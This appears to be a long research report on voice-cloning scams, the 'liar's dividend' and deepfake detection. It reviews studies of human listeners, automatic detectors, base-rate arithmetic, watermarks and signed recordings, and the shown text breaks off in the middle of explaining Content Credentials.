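A leader who said something shameful can claim that the evidence is AI-generated. Researchers call the benefit of this claim the liar's dividend. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked conversation between him and two other men was AI-generated, but investigations found it authentic. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of it, while two (1.9%) expressed trust.

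Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, local slang and inside jokes. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now. Others cited Ardol's reputation. Mohamed also studied replies to a fake recording of Sudan's army chief. Only 10.3% of the reasons given for distrusting it concerned AI, while 37% concerned the person who posted it. People mostly judged both recordings by whom they already disliked. The figures cannot show how many Sudanese Ardol convinced, because popular comments under a politician's post are not a representative sample of the public.

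A bishop may get a more sympathetic hearing. In Cameroon, a video appeared to show Bishop Sosthène Bayemi of Obala making sexual suggestions to a woman. Local church leaders said it was AI-generated, while the diocese said only that verification was under way, according to OSV News' *Deepfake claims emerge as Cameroonian bishop faces viral misconduct video*. Neither the alleged misconduct nor the use of AI has been established. OSV News reported that one priest urged caution by recalling the fake speech to Traoré. His reasoning was sound, but the same argument could be made about a genuine video, and it becomes more persuasive each time a forgery is exposed.

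Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments give some evidence of how well a leader could dismiss a genuine video as a deepfake. When participants were falsely told that a real confession was a deepfake, their average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also lowered the rating significantly, to 1.49 (d = 0.60), which suggests that such reminders can make people distrust real speech more widely. In the third experiment, the false warning made a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. The warnings came from researchers with no apparent reason to lie, so an accused leader's own denial would probably be less effective with sceptics, though it might be more effective with a devoted congregation.

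### Are close communities easier to manipulate?

The Pikesville forger knew the staff's names and the school's vocabulary, and these details made the clip convincing. He also knew which accusation would hurt. Malone said the words felt true because they matched racism he had experienced, so part of the clip's credibility came from the community's history.

The principal's close ties to the school also helped him. Former colleagues defended his character, and he could name a suspect on the first day because he knew who had a grudge. But many current and former students believed the recording. People who see a principal in the corridor for years evidently learn little about what he says in private, and a forger who claims to reveal a leader's private opinions avoids the subjects that community members know best.

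Most of the clip's viewers must have lived elsewhere, and the activist who demanded Eiswert's dismissal addressed a national audience, so a tight community explains little of the clip's reach. The harm was local: threats, blocked phone lines and teachers' fear of hidden microphones.

Members of a small community can ask the leader whether a statement is real. This works best when the leader answers quickly and has no obvious motive to lie. Eiswert answered quickly but had a clear reason to lie. Bishop Bayemi's advisers told him not to address the video, which may have been legally prudent but left his parishioners without his account to weigh against it.

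The experiments cannot settle the question, because they tested people individually and used fictional characters or national politicians. None let members of a real congregation discuss a forged clip of their own pastor and then hear the pastor's reply. News reports rarely cover forgeries that a few phone calls exposed, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often a leader's denial fails.

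## Experiments on whether people detect and obey cloned voices

A churchgoer who answers a call in the pastor's voice has to judge whether the speaker is human, whether the speaker is the pastor, and whether to do what the caller asks. A synthetic voice may sound human without sounding much like the pastor, and a listener who notices something odd may still pay. Most experiments test the first judgment, several test the second, and only a few test the third, which determines whether anyone loses money.

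### Does the voice sound human?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the first two judgments on separate groups of listeners. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service, to clone the voices of 220 people living in the United States. One group of 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them clones, and labelled each one real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly labelled 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. Guessing would score 50%, so the group could hear some difference, but about a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

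The clips averaged only about five seconds. Listeners did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted ones, and 83.3% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The follow-up had only 25 clips, too few to show whether length or spontaneity made the difference. Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who doubt a caller should keep the conversation going with open-ended questions, but people can't do this with a recorded voice message.

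The paper's 2024 preprint discloses that Farid co-founded a company that develops ways to detect AI-generated content, which gives him a commercial interest in people needing such tools. But other teams have obtained similar results. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 listening studies and found accuracy of between 60% and 80% in many of them.

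Participants in such studies know they are looking for fakes, and Barrington and colleagues warn that people who are paying less attention may be easier to fool. Gohsen and colleagues tested one kind of distraction by playing real and cloned newsreader voices to 30 people, who sometimes had to do a simple memory task while listening. The task did not generally reduce accuracy, and participants who watched related news footage while listening did significantly better. But unlike a parishioner answering the phone, these participants also knew that some of the voices were fake.

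Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones can sound as real as recordings of human voices. Listeners did not judge the AI voices more human than the real ones, although people sometimes judge AI-generated faces more human than photographs of real faces. They rated the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones, and some of them as more trustworthy, which could help someone impersonating a bishop. However, the researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the AI and human recordings, which may have made the real speakers sound less lifelike.

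### Poorer hearing or growing suspicion?

The largest listening study suggests that people now doubt genuine speech more than they used to. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they heard a clip, called it real or fake, and immediately learned the answer. They made 35,532 judgments, and the fakes came from 138 speech systems. In an earlier version of the game, published in 2021, 472 people judged fakes from 13 systems. Accuracy on fakes barely changed between the two versions, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. An automatic detector running alongside scored about 95% both times. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of all recordings, rather than worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

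Signal detection theory offers a way to check this conclusion. It separates how well listeners can tell fake clips from genuine ones, called sensitivity, from how readily they answer "fake", called bias. Let H be the share of fakes that listeners call fake, and F the share of genuine clips that they call fake, which is the rate of false alarms. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d′, and bias, written c, are then

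d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A listener who cannot tell the two kinds of clip apart has a d′ of 0. A negative c means that the listener leans towards "fake". In the 2021 game H was 0.729 and F was 1 − 0.727 = 0.273, which gives

d′ = 0.61 − (−0.60) = 1.21 and c = −½ × (0.61 − 0.60) ≈ 0.

In the 2026 game H was 0.712 and F was 1 − 0.641 = 0.359, which gives

d′ = 0.56 − (−0.36) = 0.92 and c = −½ × (0.56 − 0.36) = −0.10.

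Bias therefore moved towards "fake", as Müller and Choong say, but sensitivity also fell by about a quarter. If players had become more suspicious but no worse at telling the clips apart, d′ would have stayed at 1.21. With F at 0.359, z(H) would then be 1.21 − 0.36 = 0.85, and players would have caught about 80% of the fakes instead of 71.2%. Accuracy on fakes stayed almost level because players found it harder to tell the clips apart but also said "fake" more often, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

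The calculation is approximate because it pools players with different habits and assumes that their impressions follow bell curves. The results also don't establish that people have changed, because the clips changed too. The 2026 fakes came from many more systems, including newer ones, and the genuine clips came from different collections. If the new genuine clips sounded stranger, false alarms would have risen without any change in attitude. Players also chose to take part, and may have differed from those of 2021. Playing the 2021 clips to new listeners would be a better test of growing suspicion.

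Applying the same formulas to the study by Barrington and colleagues, and to the commercial speech services in the 2026 game, gives the following:

| Study and type of fake | Fakes called fake (H) | Genuine clips called fake (F) | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game, all fakes | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
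| Müller and Choong, 2026 game, commercial services only | 61.3% | 35.9% | 0.65 | – |
| Barrington and colleagues, ElevenLabs clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The two studies found nearly the same sensitivity for commercial voices, about 0.7. This is probably the most useful figure for leader impersonation, because commercial voice services are easy to get. The studies differ on bias, with listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues leaning slightly towards "real". The direction of bias may depend on how researchers set up the task, which is another reason not to treat the shift in the game as a change in society.

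False alarms matter because genuine messages greatly outnumber forged ones. Suppose a congregation receives 100 genuine voice messages from its pastor for every forged one (an invented ratio). A member who judged them at the 2026 rates would reject about 36 of the genuine messages and have a 71% chance of rejecting the forgery, so only about 2% of the messages she rejected would be forged. In practice she would probably say "fake" less often than players who knew that half the clips were synthetic, but then she would miss more forgeries.

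Practice helps only a little. Players' accuracy in the game averaged 67.0% over their first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15 rounds, and it levelled off after about 20. The game also showed players the right answer after every clip, which doesn't happen on ordinary phone calls.

Scam scripts seem to make the task harder. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 openings of scam calls, half spoken by AI and half by humans. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time. They could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so this score should not be compared with 50%, although the researchers call it worse than chance. Participants' sensitivity of about zero is stronger evidence that they could not tell the voices apart. Most took "um", pauses and emotion as signs of a human speaker, although the AI clips contained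 them too. The nine or so who had attended cybersecurity training still got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong. The AI voices were stock voices, not clones of particular people, and the human speakers were reading a script, which may have made them sound artificial.

*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* summarises a much larger survey experiment that also found strong suspicion of human callers. Each of 4,100 US adults judged one recording or transcript of a call. Those who heard a recording correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but human voices only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. Much of their apparent skill at spotting AI therefore came from labelling most callers as AI.

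Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of each clip that sounded synthetic. Participants did worse than chance on clips that were synthetic throughout. The scoring may exaggerate this failure because it scored each fifth of a second separately, so a listener who correctly suspected a clip but marked only its oddest moment would score badly. Participants rated the voice quality of real and synthetic speech differently, so they may have heard differences that they did not recognise as signs of AI. A label saying that the audio came from a trusted source had no overall effect on accuracy.

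### Does it sound like this person?

Listeners accept most clones as the real speaker when they compare the two voices directly. Without mentioning AI, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to a second group of 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" for 83.3% of the pairs.

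Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, found a noticeably lower figure. They collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, using genuine clips from interviews and podcasts and clones made with a commercial system from Cartesia. Listeners judged a clone and its source to be the same speaker in 59% of responses. They matched two genuine recordings of one person in only 69% of responses, so the lower figure may not mean that the clones were poor.

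| Pair of clips | "Same" answers, Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same" answers, Tang and Groh (all responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of one genuine recording | Not tested | 91% |
| Two genuine clips of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A genuine clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83.3% | 59% |
| Genuine clips of two similar speakers | 11.1% | 26% |

The difference probably comes mainly from the genuine recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered prompts through the same web application, so two clips of one person probably varied little. Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews. They also made each clone from the second interview and compared it with a clip from the first, so the clone could pick up the differences between the two occasions. Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Flexible voices* that researchers have often removed this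 natural variation from their experiments, and so have studied how people tell two speakers apart more than how people realise that two different-sounding clips come from one speaker.

The results look much more alike if the score for a clone is placed between the scores for a different speaker and for the real one. The fraction of that distance that a clone covers is

(clone − different speaker) / (same speaker − different speaker).

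Two studies suggest that a clone gets roughly four fifths of the way from a similar-sounding stranger to the real speaker. The fraction is (83.3 − 11.1) / (100 − 11.1) ≈ 0.81 for Barrington and colleagues and (59 − 26) / (69 − 26) ≈ 0.77 for Tang and Groh. The two fractions may be close partly by luck, since one study reports medians and the other averages, and they used different cloning systems.

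In Tang and Groh's study, a listener's impression was weak evidence of whether a voice was cloned. Listeners answered "different" for 41% of the clones and 31% of the genuine pairs, so an impression that the voice was wrong multiplies the odds of a fake by 0.41 / 0.31, or about 1.3. If a member starts with a 20% suspicion that a voice message is forged, thinking "that didn't sound like him" should raise it only to about 25%, and thinking "that was definitely him" should lower it only to about 18%. A genuine message recorded in an unfamiliar room can also sound wrong.

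Tang and Groh found that when speaker-recognition software rated synthetic and genuine clips as equally and highly similar to the real speaker, listeners were less likely to judge the synthetic clips to be the same speaker. The high similarity scores that developers report for their cloning systems may therefore overstate how often people would accept the clones.

### Voices that listeners know

Most of these listeners were judging voices they did not know, whereas parishioners may have heard their pastor every week for years. Research on natural voices shows that familiarity greatly helps people recognise a speaker. In an experiment described in *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, people sorted expressive recordings by speaker. The median number of groups was two among people who knew the voices and nine among those who did not, because they mistook recordings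 of one person for different people. Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2022), in *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, ran a similar test with clips from the television comedy *Derry Girls*. Knowing the characters' voices helped more than knowing their Northern Irish accents.

*Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people form a stronger memory of a voice if they have heard it often and in varied situations. A church member who has heard the pastor preach, joke and comfort people at a funeral would then know the voice better than someone who has heard only the sermons.

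It is less clear whether this knowledge helps people detect a clone. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues suggest that people who know the speaker well may be harder to fool. Such listeners may notice a wrong rhythm or vowel that a stranger would miss. But they also readily accept that one person can sound very different from day to day, so they may hear a slightly odd clone and assume that the pastor has a cold. Phone calls may make detection harder, because phone lines remove part of the sound and *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* notes that filtering a voice generally makes it harder to recognise.

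Tests with cloned celebrity voices have found little benefit from knowing the voice. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played real and cloned voices of Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish listeners. The listeners classified 76.7% of clips correctly when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few listeners, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also cite an earlier survey of 200 people that found a large benefit, with about 80% accuracy for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones.

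Speaking style mattered more in the Spanish test. Listeners correctly judged 74.5% of the interview clips but only 57.5% of the audiobook clips, perhaps because the hesitations of spontaneous speech are harder to clone. A prepared appeal for donations sounds more like an audiobook than an interview, so members might have more trouble recognising a forged appeal than a forged conversation.

Tang and Groh also asked listeners to name the first speaker in each pair, and counted a judgment as familiar if the listener chose the right name. About 22% of judgments were familiar, but some of these were probably lucky guesses, because listeners chose from only four names or "I don't know". For familiar judgments, Tang and Groh report only how well software predicted the listeners' answers. The correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.66 for all judgments, though the drop may only reflect the smaller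 number of judgments. The paper does not report how often familiar listeners accepted the clones, but other researchers could calculate this from the public data, which mark each judgment as familiar or not.

The closest test to a congregation hearing its leader is an older study in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor, who, like a preacher, speaks to the same audience for long stretches. Listeners who knew the professor correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases, according to Gohsen and colleagues. The study's 102 participants could choose between "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" and "no idea", so 50% is not the right standard here either. The 37% figure also doesn't measure how often listeners mistook genuine recordings for fakes. It does show that regularly hearing someone speak did not reliably protect listeners, even from older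 cloning technology. Current systems need far less audio, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with a current clone of a pastor or head teacher.

### Will the listener comply?

In the survey of 4,100 US adults, 16.5% said they would comply with the scam request or were unsure. This share depended heavily on the story. It was highest, at 36.1%, for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress, followed by 32.6% for a donation appeal and 24.1% for a call about a grandmother and the police, both read by a human.

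The researchers compared the stories by the odds that participants would or might have complied. The odds for the sister's call were 0.361 / 0.639 ≈ 0.56, which was 5.33 times the odds for a call about a credit card. This implies a compliance rate of roughly 10% for the credit card call, again counting those who might have complied. The odds for donation appeals were about three times those for the credit card call. Both of these callers were strangers, so a charitable request can persuade people even without a familiar voice.

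These figures do not measure the effect of copying someone the listener knows. There were 4,100 participants, so the voice presumably belonged to a stranger, and listeners had to imagine that she was their sister. Her call also differed from the credit card call in voice and story, so the higher figure may be due to the story alone. In a real call, some participants who answered "unsure" might have hung up, and some who were sure they would refuse might have given in under pressure.

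The best predictor of participants' answers was how persuasive they found the caller, whether or not they thought the voice was AI. This is a correlation, and people already inclined to say yes may have rated the caller as persuasive for that reason. But it fits the deepfake experiments in which a confession still influenced viewers after they learned it was fake. Teaching members to be wary of certain requests may therefore protect them better than teaching them to spot synthetic speech.

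In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers simulated scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends, copying one person's voice and calling the other from what looked like a trusted number. They found the combination "highly persuasive", and both members of the pairs thought it would work especially well in a family emergency. The callers who impersonated a bishop to Spanish nuns used a similar story, claiming he needed €5,000 for surgery. With 14 participants, the study is too small to give a reliable compliance rate, and it cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the phone number.

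Research on live calls also suggests that suspicion does not always stop people from complying. According to Bhatti and colleagues, people in a telephone study from before the spread of voice cloning often went along with scam calls even though they voiced doubts (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019, *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*). Bhatti and colleagues also cite controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues in which an automated AI caller obtained sensitive information at substantial rates. Listening tests may underestimate compliance because they use recordings, which cannot answer objections as a live caller can. But a live call also lets a community member ask something that only the real leader would know.

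In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2026) cold-called blind and sighted people with scam stories about interest rates or Social Security. A control group heard no warning, while others heard either a short spoken warning or one tailored to the call. As the title indicates, people did heed the warnings. A similar experiment could compare a request in a leader's cloned voice with the same request in a stranger's voice, if the leader and the congregation agreed in advance to take part in tests.

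The listening studies included few older people, who make up a large share of many congregations. Only six of the 1,258 VIPBench listeners who answered a questionnaire were 65 or older. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, but they compared only players aged 18 to 49. Barrington and colleagues found that age made no significant difference to accuracy among listeners as old as 77, but the listeners' average age was 35.

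LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over. Many said they relied on people they trusted to help them recognise scams, but the researchers did not test how they would respond to a call. A scammer who cloned a pastor's voice could exploit this habit, because a church member who relies on the pastor's judgment may obey the voice without asking anyone else.

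## Automatic detection, watermarks and signed recordings

On clean recordings, software is better than people at telling synthetic speech from real speech. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their listening game judged 94.5% of clips correctly. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on speech from autoregressive models, which build an utterance one code at a time as ZONOS3-Mini does, and to 84.7% on speech from diffusion models, which turn random noise into speech in small steps. It was at least 90% on each of the other eight families of speech system. The weak result on autoregressive models matters most, because these models dominate open-source speech generation. These figures may overstate the detector's accuracy on unfamiliar systems, because the test clips came from public collections and its training data were partly public, so it may have been trained on speech from some of the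 same systems.

### How a clip becomes a verdict

A detector first turns the clip into numbers. These can come from a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy at each frequency over time, or from a large neural network that has learned general patterns of speech. A separate neural network, trained on labelled examples, then searches the numbers for traces of synthesis. Sun and colleagues point to slight errors in individual vowels and consonants as one such trace, since cloning systems tend to average out the details that make a person's pronunciation distinctive.

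The second network produces two numbers, f for "fake" and r for "real". In the systems that Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, tested at Microsoft, the score is

s = ½ × (f − r),

so a higher score points towards a fake. Users of commercial products normally see a percentage instead. The standard conversion is 1 / (1 + e^(−2s)), which turns a score of 0 into 50% and a score of 1 into about 88%. This percentage is not the chance that a particular voice message is forged. It depends on the mix of real and fake clips in the training data, which usually contain a far higher share of fakes than anyone's phone receives.

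The software flags every clip that scores above a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more fakes. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips flagged. A detector that guesses has an equal error rate of 50%. The measure is useful for comparing detectors, but a bank or a phone company would rarely choose that threshold. Delgado and colleagues prefer to set the false alarm rate at 1% and report how many fakes the detector then misses.

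Changing the threshold for labeling a clip as AI can make a detector look better without improving its scores. In 2024 NPR, the US public radio network, submitted 84 clips to AI Voice Detector. The company's chief executive said that a score of 60% or more meant AI, and by that rule 20 verdicts were wrong. The company then updated its website so that only scores of 80% or more meant "highly likely" to be AI and anything from 20% to 80% was inconclusive, but most of the clips' scores stayed the same.

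### Speech from new generators

Detectors learn from the speech systems available when they are trained, and they often fail on later ones. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight publicly available detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems. The best had an equal error rate of 28.98%. Four had rates of 47% or more, about as bad as guessing. The hardest system to detect was a voice conversion program, the kind of software an impostor could use on a live call. No detector had an error rate below 41% on it.

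Commercial products do much better on a leaderboard run by the speech-evaluation company Podonos. Its test has 4,524 English clips, half of them real, and only Podonos knows which ones. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports that 13 of 28 systems reached 95% accuracy in October 2026, up from two of eight in May. Its authors work for the winning company, whose two models made three errors each. Of the 11 systems that anyone can download, nine scored between 48% and 63%. A journalist or parish volunteer who tries a free detector may therefore get a nearly worthless verdict.

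The leaderboard probably overstates how well the top products work. Vendors see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so poor results can stay hidden. The real speech comes from three well-known public collections of people reading aloud. Developers may also have used these collections in training, and a detector could score well partly by recognising them. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* also acknowledges that the test covers only English and will need updating as new generators appear. Paying for a product does not guarantee a good one. At their default thresholds, the commercial systems flagged between 0.1% and 53.7% of the real clips as fake and missed up to 30.5% of the fakes.

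Detectors did worse in a small test by journalists. In August 2025, *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*, by the German broadcaster DW, tried free tools on ten clips in several languages, some of which mixed natural and synthetic speech. The detector from the company Hiya got four right, three of them in English, and the research tool Deepfake Total got seven. A third site's six detection models sometimes gave results ranging from 0.1% to 99% for the same clip. Hiya's system scored 99.14% on the Podonos leaderboard fourteen months later. Ten clips are too few to measure accuracy, and the product may have improved, but the test's social media material was also much closer to what a worried parishioner would upload.

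### Phone lines, apps and other languages

A phone call removes part of the sound, including some of the traces that detectors need. Podonos has prepared telephone versions of its clips but has not yet published results for them. The most realistic evidence comes from Delgado and colleagues, who had 80 people telephone call-centre staff and improvise honest and fraudulent conversations, using any cloning tools they liked for the fraudulent ones. With false alarms fixed at 1%, the best overall system caught 88.2% of the fakes that callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those they played through a loudspeaker.

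That system was trained partly on synthetic speech sent through real phone calls. This helped more on the realistic calls than training on a much larger quantity of artificially processed speech. Detectors for phone fraud may therefore improve quickly if phone companies and banks share suitable recordings, although customers may object.

Internet calls also make fake speech harder to detect. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent English and Chinese speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained on the original files had an equal error rate of 5.42% on such files and 13.79% on the transmitted versions. These services suppress noise and compress speech to keep words clear, which can also remove the fine detail that reveals a fake. Training the detector on pairs of clips from before and after transmission reduced the error rate on transmitted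 speech to 6.77%. Detectors trained on eight existing public datasets had overall error rates between 34% and 50%.

Ordinary file compression can do as much damage. Converting the fakes to MP3 raised the error rate of Sharma and Wang's best detector from 26.7% to 48.4%, while adding white noise lowered it to 17.4%. But Sharma and Wang processed only the synthetic clips, so the detector may have been responding to the compression or noise itself. The effect of re-recording is clearer. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested clips in six languages and found that re-recording raised the best detector's error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%, almost entirely because the detector missed more fakes.

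There is less evidence for languages other than English. Univaso and San Segundo (2025), in *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, tested Hive's commercial detector on clones of one Argentine man's voice. It correctly judged all four genuine recordings to be real. For clones speaking new sentences, its estimated probability of a fake averaged 86% but went as low as 12%, and noise or distortion sometimes made it miss a clone altogether. One speaker is too few to generalise from. The researchers also used recordings of 12 English-speaking public figures to test speaker-recognition software that Argentine forensic laboratories use. Its error rate rose from 6% to 20% when one of the voices was a clone. None of these teams reports results for Haitian Creole, so a congregation like those NovaTech recruited from could not know how well these detectors would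 work for it.

### How often an alarm is right

As with human listeners, the value of a detector's alarm depends partly on how common fakes are among the messages it checks. Let p be the share of messages that are fake. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of genuine messages that it passes. The share of alarms that are correct is then

(sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

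Müller and Choong's figure of 94.5% is overall accuracy, so this example assumes for simplicity that sensitivity and specificity are both 94.5%. If one message in 1,000 is fake, 100,000 messages contain 100 fakes. The detector flags about 95 of them, along with about 5,495 (5.5%) of the 99,900 genuine messages, so only 1.7% of its 5,590 alarms are correct. If one message in ten is fake, about 66% of the detector's alarms are correct.

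The same formula gives these results for the better systems:

| Detector and test | Fakes caught | Genuine clips flagged | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is fake | Correct alarms if 1 in 10 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, mixed clips | 94.5% (assumed) | 5.5% (assumed) | 1.7% | 66% |
| Delgado and colleagues, calls with a loudspeaker | 76.3% | 1% | 7% | 89% |
| Delgado and colleagues, calls with direct feed | 88.2% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
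| Best Podonos result, clean English clips | About 100% | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |

If one message in 1,000 were fake, half of the alarms from even the best detector on the leaderboard would be false. Someone who receives ten calls a day would get a false alarm about every other day at a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, and about every ten days at 1%. People who get false warnings about calls from their own relatives and pastor would probably soon ignore the warnings or switch them off.

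Detectors are therefore much more useful for checking suspicious requests than for screening every call. If a treasurer runs the detector only on unexpected voice messages that ask for money, one in ten or more of them may well be fake, and most alarms will be right. A clean result still doesn't prove that a message is genuine. If one such message in ten is fake and the detector misses 23.7% of fakes, as with the loudspeaker calls, about 2.6% of the messages that pass are forged. A treasurer might accept that risk for a $50 reimbursement but should not accept it for a transfer of the building fund.

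### Products that screen live calls

Most detectors work on stored files. *SENTRY* (2026), which proposes a live detector, notes that this is too late for phone fraud, because by the time someone has analysed a recording, the call is over and the money has gone.

GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators' trade body, describes a phone app from the South Korean operator LG Uplus that screens calls live. The app transcribes the conversation on the phone, so the audio never leaves the device, and a small language model checks whether the conversation resembles a scam. The developers trained this model on anonymised data from real cases, supplied by the police and the national forensic service. A separate module checks for a synthetic voice. If the app finds a likely fraud, it sounds an alert and shows a warning.

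Checking the words of a call as well as the voice is a sensible way around the base-rate problem. A request for an urgent transfer is far more likely to be fraudulent than an average call, so a synthetic voice is stronger evidence of fraud there. The transcript can also expose a scammer who uses their own voice. But there is little evidence of how well the app works. LG Uplus reports 95% accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month, without a false-alarm rate or separate figures for the voice and transcript checks. It is unclear how many of the detected calls were really scams.

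Calls to one bank give a rough idea of how rare synthetic callers are. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, says its software analysed over 2.4 million calls to the bank in 2025 and detected about 1,010 synthetic voices, or roughly one in 2,400 calls. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 24,000 alarms, so the bank must have used a much stricter threshold or some further check. (On the Podonos test, the company's detector flagged 53.7% of real clips at its default setting.) A strict threshold misses more fakes, and some of the 1,010 calls may have been false alarms or legitimate callers using an assistant. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower, but it seems closer to one in 1,000 than to one in ten. The rate for calls to a congregation could be quite different.

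### Watermarks

A detector has to find traces that a speech system left by accident, whereas a watermark is a signal that the system's developer deliberately hides in generated media so that software can later recognise it as synthetic. In a typical design, a small network makes changes to the finished speech that are too slight for people to hear, and a matching network, the reader, checks for them. Some watermarks only indicate that the audio is synthetic. Others carry a short string of bits that can identify the product or even the customer account that produced it.

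Reading a string of bits gives good control over false alarms. Suppose the string has 16 bits and the reader gets random bits from an unmarked clip. The chance that all 16 match is 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. If compression has damaged the clip, the reader may have to allow a few errors. Allowing up to two wrong bits raises the number of acceptable strings to 1 + 16 + 120 = 137, and the chance of a false match to 137 in 65,536, or about 1 in 480. If a watermark has to survive damage such as compression, its designers therefore need to use a longer string or accept more false matches.

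The greatest technical difficulty comes from neural codecs, which use neural networks to compress speech. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains why they are more destructive to watermarks than older compression. A neural codec reduces the speech to a short learned description and then synthesises new sound from it. ZONOS3-Mini describes a second of speech in 1,800 bits, compared with 256,000 for uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample. To be about 140 times smaller, the description has to drop most of what listeners cannot hear, and watermarks are designed to be inaudible.

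Ordinary use can destroy a watermark, even if nobody is trying to remove it. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) reports that existing methods for marking finished speech fail under neural codecs and noise-removal software, both routinely used to store and transmit audio. *NeuMark* (2026) reports that a neural codec can destroy even a watermark that withstands ordinary signal processing.

Several researchers have proposed sturdier watermarks. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, trained a system with particular neural codecs in the loop and found promising robustness to codecs not used in training. Chernin and Fetaya use an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that the decoder can repair damaged ones. Strengthening a watermark tends to make it more audible, and both *NeuMark* and the study of codec-internal watermarks examine that trade-off. These methods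 are real progress, but none of this work shows that a watermark would survive if the recording were played from one phone into another and forwarded twice.

The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a recording is genuine. An impostor can use a system that adds no watermark, and transmission may have erased one. If w is the share of forged messages that still carry a readable watermark on arrival, finding none multiplies the odds of a forgery by 1 − w. For example, if w is 30% (an invented figure) and a member initially thinks there is a 20% chance of forgery (odds of 0.25), finding no watermark lowers the odds to 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, or a probability of about 15%, so the member should be almost as suspicious as before.

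Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than finding none, but it is still not conclusive. Methods that mark finished speech can also mark genuine speech. If the marking tool is public, someone could add a watermark to a real recording of a leader's misconduct and cite it as proof that the recording is AI-generated.

### Signed recordings

Someone who makes a genuine recording can also attach proof of its provenance, meaning checkable information about where it came from and how it was altered. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The public name for the information is Content Credentials. For an audio file, it works like this:

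1. The recording or editing software lists facts about the file, such as when someone made it, with which tool, what edits followed and whether AI generated any part.
2. The software calculates a hash of the audio data. This is a number of fixed length that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes.
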